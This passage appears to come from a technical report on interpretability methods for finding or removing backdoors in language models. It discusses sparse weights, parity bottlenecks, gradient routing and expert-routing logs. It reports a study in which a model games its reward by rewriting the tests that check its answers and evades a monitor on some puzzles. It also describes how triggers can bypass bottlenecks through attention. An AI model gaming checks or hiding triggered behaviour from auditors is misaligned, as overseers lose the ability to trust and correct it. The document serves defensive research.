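A developer may be able to make a bilinear model by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reported in 2024 that they had converted TinyLlama-1.1B, which has SwiGLU layers, in this way. They used the adjustable form of SwiGLU, with the nonlinear function $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, which makes the layer bilinear when $\beta=0$. They describe lowering $\beta$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and then training for another 280 million. TinyLlama's original training used 3 trillion tokens,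 so the conversion used about 0.013% as much data.

The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the loss of a copy given the same extra training with $\beta$ unchanged, so it gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The difference was still shrinking when training stopped, and the researchers tried only one schedule for lowering $\beta$.

This result qualifies Tarasov and colleagues' point that a bilinear layer has to be trained from scratch, but it does not let an auditor read the original model. The fine-tuning changes the weights, so a backdoor could weaken or disappear in the converted copy but still work in the original. The conversion also leaves ordinary attention in place. The TinyLlama work did not test whether a backdoor survives conversion, which could be done by measuring attack success before and after.

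### Why removing gates would not remove conditionals

Removing the gates from feed-forward layers would slow training and would not prevent hidden conditionals, because a couple of ReLU neurons can reverse an answer when a trigger is present, and attention would still multiply signals.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example from a trained model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their transformers, built at OpenAI, have ungated feed-forward layers like GPT-2's. One learned to complete Python code by writing `.add` after a variable that held a set and `+=` after one that held a string. An attention head first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

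Removing conditionals altogether would also remove abilities that users need. The word "not" has to reverse the effect of both "good" and "bad", as in the negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found. Changing the system prompt can likewise reverse which questions an assistant should answer. A bank's prompt might tell it to discuss loans and decline questions about cooking, while a recipe site's prompt might tell it to do the opposite. The proof about Paris and Lyon shows that no sum of separate effects can produce this reversal, so a network that can follow both prompts already has the kind of interaction that a trigger needs. Designers can still try to limit how many signals meet at one point, or to confine bad behaviour to a part of the network that they can delete.

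### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues limit the number of connections by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They start with all weights in use and gradually keep fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

To test whether this makes models easier to understand, they used 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of components that can do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is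 present, and another detects which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and passes on the second neuron's signal.

In one case, reading a circuit revealed inputs that make the model fail. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, then closes a list with two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold and with one otherwise. The researchers predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. They also predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close the list with only one. This happened too, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

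These inputs are accidental triggers, and the researchers found them by understanding the mechanism. But they knew which task to study and spent about a day on each circuit. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no examples of it. The researchers are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit for quotation marks without examples of the task, because its main components have only 41 connections. They think the circuit for counting brackets, whose main components have 283, would be hard to trace that way. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is encouraging because it finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

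Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect such models ever to match the leading ones. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark.

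The 20 tasks did not include a planted trigger, so it is unknown whether a backdoor would form an equally small circuit. Sparsity does not rule out a backdoor, because a neuron needs only two inputs to combine a trigger with a request. Christiano and colleagues proved that detecting a trigger in a Boolean circuit can be computationally infeasible in the worst case. Sparsity does not avoid this problem, because Boolean circuits can be built from gates with at most two inputs each, which already makes them extremely sparse.

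### Parity bottlenecks

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, limit the signals that reach each feed-forward layer. Before the layer runs, their ParityTransformer rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a long fixed list. The layer receives only this combination, so it cannot respond to anything outside those few features. A sparse autoencoder gives no such guarantee, because researchers train it after the model is trained and the model does not use it.

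Storing a long list of feature directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each direction from the feature's number. It writes the number in binary and, for each coordinate of the direction, counts the ones among certain digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. With a stream of 2,048 numbers, this can produce about 4 million directions, and the cosine similarity between any two is no more than about 0.04 in absolute value. The model also saves time by arranging features in levels and scoring only those linked to features it has already selected.

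At 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. Each token also took at least 1.2 times as long to process. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute overall, a far smaller increase than for weight-sparse models.

In return, researchers could change the model's answers in three well-studied tasks by editing fewer features than they needed to with sparse autoencoders on ordinary models. However, automatically generated explanations of the features were less accurate. The model also has no bottleneck in attention, because adding one there made the features less interpretable. A trigger could therefore still change which tokens the model attends to without passing through a bottleneck.

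Unlike Gao and colleagues, these researchers planted a trigger. They inserted "deploy" followed by "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned a smaller ParityTransformer on it. They gave the model new texts containing "deploy" and used its features to search for the altered documents, 100 of which were hidden among 12,800 normal ones. The search found more altered documents than one starting from ordinary text and did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, but most of the documents it returned were normal. Because the researchers supplied the trigger, the experiment tests whether a developer can trace a known backdoor to its source. A plain text search would do this better for a fixed phrase, but it would not work for a trigger such as rudeness.

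### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls where a network learns a behaviour. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight. The method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these adjustments, so that selected examples change only a chosen part of the network. The developer can delete that part after training.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed what a model learned from the word "California" into a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also came to promote related words, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", which they had not routed. They call this *absorption*. A developer can rarely identify every harmful example, but absorption may put what the model learns from the unlabelled ones into the same removable part as what it learns from the labelled ones.

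Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They treated three groups of text differently:

| Training text | Effect on the removable part | Effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly biology | Learns | Does not change |
| Clearly other subjects | Switched off | Learns |
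| Uncertain | Learns | Learns |

The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. After the removable part was deleted, restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. This suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone, unlike the backdoor, which pirate talk had only suppressed.

The loss in performance can be larger. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a stricter form of routing to confine memorised text to certain neurons. The resulting model performed worse than a standard one, and removing those neurons reduced its performance further.

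The largest test so far concerns *reward hacking*, earning a high score in training in a way the developer did not intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. With each answer, the model also returned the test that checked it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected one way of cheating but missed others. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that method but cheated on about 26% of puzzles in a way the monitor missed.

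With routing, the researchers left the score unchanged and let flagged answers adjust only a removable set of neurons. The model learned to cheat in the way the monitor could detect, and did so on up to 38% of puzzles. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

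They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on programming transcripts, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When a prompt asked for cheating, the routed model never cheated on 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. This is close to a test of triggered behaviour, but the trigger was an open instruction. The researchers also trained only one model with each method. Ward and colleagues report that routing often leaves a model worse at the intended task than penalties do, partly because useful skills can end up in the neurons the researchers delete.

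None of these experiments planted a hidden trigger. The main obstacle is that a developer must label some of the bad examples, and someone who secretly poisons the data will not provide labels. Routing might still help if a filter caught some of the poisoned examples. Iwahana and colleagues found that backdoors with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways, so what the model learns from the missed examples might also end up in the removable part. Researchers could test this by poisoning a training set, labelling a fifth of the poisoned examples, and measuring how often the attack succeeds after they delete the removable part.

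### Logging which experts run

Expert routing, despite the similar name, happens while the model runs. It restricts which weights process each token, and many current models already use it for efficiency, so auditors can examine it without reducing performance. The router's choice is also an unusually easy gate to record. For Kimi K3, this takes only 16 numbers per token in each routed layer, whereas a SwiGLU layer has thousands of continuous gate values.

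Researchers have built backdoors that use expert routing (*Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, 2025). A routing log could help expose such a backdoor if the trigger caused an unusual choice of experts. Like the crosscoder interaction score, though, the log can show this only when the text contains the trigger.

Evidence from ordinary prompts suggests that the signal may be weak. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) examined a model with 256 experts across its layers. Harmful and harmless prompts both used a large share of these experts, and how often each expert ran separated the two kinds of prompt only modestly. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how much each expert matters to the output, was concentrated in far fewer experts. An expert can therefore run often with little influence on the output, so a log of routing choices is not enough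 to identify the experts that matter.

An auditor who already suspects a phrase can test the gate by running a question without the phrase, recording which experts process each token, and then adding the phrase while forcing the question's tokens through the same experts. If the payload disappears, the backdoor depends on the change in routing. If it remains, the trigger must also work through attention or through gates inside the experts.
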